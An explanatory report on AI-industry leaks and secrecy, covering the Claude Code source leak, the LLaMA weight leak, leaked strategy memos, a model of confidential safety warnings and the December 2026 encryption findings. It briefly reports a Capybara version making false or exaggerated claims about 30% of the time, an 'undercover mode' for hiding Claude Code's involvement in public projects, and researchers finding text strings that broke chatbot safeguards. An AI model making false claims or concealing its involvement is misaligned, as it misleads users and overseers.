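- Kairos, an agent that would run constantly in the background, with a component called autoDream to merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions
- Ultraplan, an agent that would send demanding tasks to the cloud
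- a voice interface, and a persona called Buddy that would comment on the user's work
- an "undercover mode" for contributing to public software projects without leaving any sign of Claude Code, which might help Anthropic test unannounced models in secret

Axios reported that many of the unreleased functions appeared to be fully built, while *Inside Claude Code* interpreted the switches as a sign of unfinished work. A competitor planning its own background agent would want to know which was right, since that affects how soon Anthropic could launch.

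The files also mentioned an unreleased model called Numbat and included a test result for Capybara, the name that had appeared in the Mythos draft. Version 8 of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims roughly 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version. Anthropic had no reason to invent a bad result in its own code, so this figure is more credible than the favorable claims in the draft. But competitors couldn't tell from the figure alone how hard the test was or whether Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

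### Trying to remove the code

Anthropic withdrew the update and sent copyright notices to GitHub, the main website for sharing code. GitHub first reported acting against a network of about 8,100 repositories (project folders). Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which quotes PCMag.

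Anthropic was never likely to remove every copy. If it had a 99.9% chance of deleting each of 8,100 copies, about eight would survive on average, and its chance of deleting them all would be only 0.03%.

AI also made it easy to produce versions that the notices didn't cover. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* describes a programmer who used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that such rewrites appeared within 48 hours and that Anthropic's notices covered only direct copies.

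No court has decided whether these rewrites are legal. Programmers may reproduce what a program does if the team writing the new version has never seen the original code, a method known as clean-room design. An AI system given the leaked code as input doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic's copyright claim may also be weak, because copyright requires human authorship and the creator of Claude Code has said that the tool writes all of its own code. Trade secret law doesn't require human authorship, but *Vibe Coding* notes that it protects code only while the code stays secret.

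Copyright notices may still deter large competitors. A company with a lot to lose in court has a reason to forbid its engineers from reading leaked code, since reading it could ruin a later clean-room defence. Competitors also learn from the notices that the code is genuine, because the sender has to claim the copyright.

### Whether competitors used it

Public evidence that a major competitor copied the leaked code is thin. The most relevant study, *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), compared the source code of eleven coding tools in July, including eight already covered in an April edition. In those three months, OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact vocabulary for "hooks", points where users insert their own commands. Codex could also import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings.

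These changes followed the leak, but OpenAI didn't need leaked code to make them. Anthropic publishes the names of its hooks for customers, and anyone who has installed Claude Code can read its settings files. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build an importer, which makes it easier for Anthropic's customers to switch.

By July, Codex also had a memory that its agents maintained across sessions, which sounds a little like autoDream. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because any developer of long-running agents needs a way to manage their memories. Stronger evidence would be an unusual design choice, or even a mistake, that appeared in both programs and that nobody could have seen from outside.

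Researchers are the best-documented users of Claude Code's unpublished source. Barbaste and colleagues analysed the tool from a "circulated source snapshot", while a parallel study excluded the tool because Anthropic had not published its source.

The leak may have helped competitors less than Axios suggested when it called the leak "a free engineering education" for every one of them. OpenAI and Google already publish the source code of their own coding tools. Barbaste and colleagues also note that the results reported for Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, on a standard coding test are in the same range as those for tools a thousand times larger. The tools ran different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good model can do well without an elaborate harness.

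### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta tried to get copies taken down, but in July it released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the leak persuaded Meta to give its models away.

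Meta reports that it trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so the project began before the LLaMA leak, and the leak could only have affected the terms of release. Within weeks of the leak, outsiders had made LLaMA run on laptops and had cheaply trained it to follow instructions, which showed Meta how much free work an open model could attract.

Meta also had reasons unrelated to the leak for releasing its models openly. It had shared an earlier language model, OPT, with researchers in 2022. Unlike OpenAI, it did not depend on selling access to its models, so it could give them away at little cost and make it harder for competitors to charge for theirs. The leak gave Meta a reason to be more cautious, since two US senators wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in June 2023 to question the company's safeguards.

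The leak of the original LLaMA weights did not expose Llama 2's weights, which Meta could have kept private. The leak may have made an open release easier to defend inside the company, but without a record of Meta's internal discussions, it is only one of several plausible influences.

### Leaked strategy

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer wrote that open-source developers were catching up quickly and cheaply, and used their work with LLaMA as the main example.

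Competitors learned from the memo what one engineer believed, not necessarily what Google planned to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later accepted that the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. A company can respond this way to a leaked opinion but not to leaked code. Meta may have found the memo encouraging, but it had already been training Llama 2 for months.

A memo by OpenAI's revenue chief that leaked in April 2026 was also about strategy rather than technology. A sales memo can help competitors by showing which customers a company wants and how it plans to win them. Claims in such a memo about who is ahead are weak evidence, because a company can easily make them whether or not they are true. Managers can also make a leaked strategy obsolete by changing it, whereas a leaked training method keeps working.

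### What secrecy hides

After a leak, a company may decide to tell fewer people about its next model. Suppose 100 employees know about a project, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. If only 20 employees know, it falls to 18%.

But those employees might also notice that something is wrong. If each has a 2% chance of spotting a hazard, the chance that anyone does falls from 87% to 33% when the group shrinks from 100 to 20. A company can reduce this loss by keeping its best safety researchers in the group, though it can't always know in advance whose expertise it will need.

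Restricting knowledge would also have done little to prevent Anthropic's leaks of March 2026, which came from a website setting and a packaging error. Automatic checks on what the company publishes could prevent such mistakes without hiding anything from colleagues. Anthropic told Nolan that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat of the packaging error, but it had already leaked Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025.

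Secrecy also excludes outside researchers. In July 2023, a group of them used models built on LLaMA to find strings of text that also broke the safeguards of ChatGPT and other closed models. The discovery required access to a model's inner workings, but it didn't require the leak, because the researchers could have asked Meta for the weights.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realised, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. These reviews make it harder for a company to hide a hazard from everyone. But outside researchers can't check the government's decisions, and competitors may not learn about a danger their own models share.

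### A confidential way to warn

A developer might be able to warn the people who can fix a problem without alerting its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* adds to its model of safety warnings a confidential channel for reporting dangers to defenders, such as the companies that maintain vulnerable software. In the worked example, a rival speeds up after 60.61% of public warnings without the channel and 8.33% with it.

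The channel works by giving advanced laboratories an alternative. A public warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, before the cost of preparing it. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, so it is worth 3.75. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if its rival speeds up. If the rival does so after a public warning with probability x, the two options are equally good when:

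4 − 3x = 3.75, so x = 0.25 / 3 = 8.33%

If the rival were more likely than this to speed up after a public warning, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn publicly, so the rival would stop speeding up in response. If the rival were less likely to speed up, no laboratory would report confidentially, and enough advanced laboratories would warn publicly that the rival would speed up every time.

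| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.18% | 31.25% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they have found | 28.28% | 32.64% |
| Pursuit after a public warning | 60.61% | 8.33% |
| Reduction in accident risk across all projects, in percentage points | 0.024 | 0.159 |

About a third of the advanced laboratories that report a danger do so in confidence. Public warnings become slightly more common overall, because laboratories have less to fear from them.

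These results depend on rewarding laboratories equally for both kinds of report. A public warning is worth 4, of which 3.25 is an outside reward, and a confidential report earns the same 3.25. If only public warnings earned it, a confidential report would be worth 0.5, no laboratory would use the confidential channel, and pursuit would stay at 60.61%. Equal rewards would be hard to arrange, since a company can't get good publicity from a secret report. A government might have to offer something else, such as faster approval or legal protection.

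The reports also have to stay secret. Only advanced laboratories use the confidential channel in this outcome, so a rival that heard about a report would know that the sender was advanced and would speed up for certain. The paper assumes that reports never leak, but its model is easy to extend. If each confidential report has a probability ℓ of leaking to the rival, a public warning and a confidential report are equally good when 4 − 3x = 3.75 − 3ℓ. The probability of pursuit after a public warning is then 8.33% plus ℓ. A 10% risk of leaks raises it to 18.33%, and at a risk of about 52% advanced laboratories abandon the channel.

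Defenders could reveal the secret by acting on it, for example if a rival notices an unusual series of urgent software updates. Laboratories might also report only in confidence because they expect rivals to treat any public warning as proof of a lead, which would leave the public uninformed.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI used something like this channel for their discoveries about encryption. They reported privately to the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to VandeHei, and Google did the same to a lesser extent. But replacing weak encryption takes work by nearly everyone who uses it, so a few defenders couldn't fix the problem quietly. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

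The companies had been more open about less dangerous results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could test the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check, because even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

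Outsiders can't check the December findings in either way. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. The dates could have helped competitors estimate how fast the companies' unreleased models were improving.

Competitors can still learn from the statement. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so another developer with a strong model has good reason to expect it could find some too. Both companies also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. Moving early is expensive, so the plan is credible evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, even though they wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public.

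Two AI companies disclosed that they had been withholding encryption weaknesses. Their earlier silence had been easy to misread. On 28 November, a week before the disclosure, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that AI companies weren't withholding encryption breakthroughs.

Partial disclosure caused confusion too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with implications for encryption. Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes on the Monday. On the Wednesday, the NSA issued its warning, but it also joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose, but with so many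 announcements and rumours at once, nobody can say how much of this the secret findings caused.

Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to slow the research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

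The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her argument.

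If she is right, secrecy can only delay other groups. Suppose five of them each have a 10% chance per year of finding the same weaknesses. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41% within a year and 65% within two. If the news that weaknesses exist doubles each group's chance to 20%, the one-year chance rises to 67%. But defenders need that news too, because few organisations would replace their encryption years early without being told why. Keeping the methods secret helps most if other organisations use the delay to move as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to.
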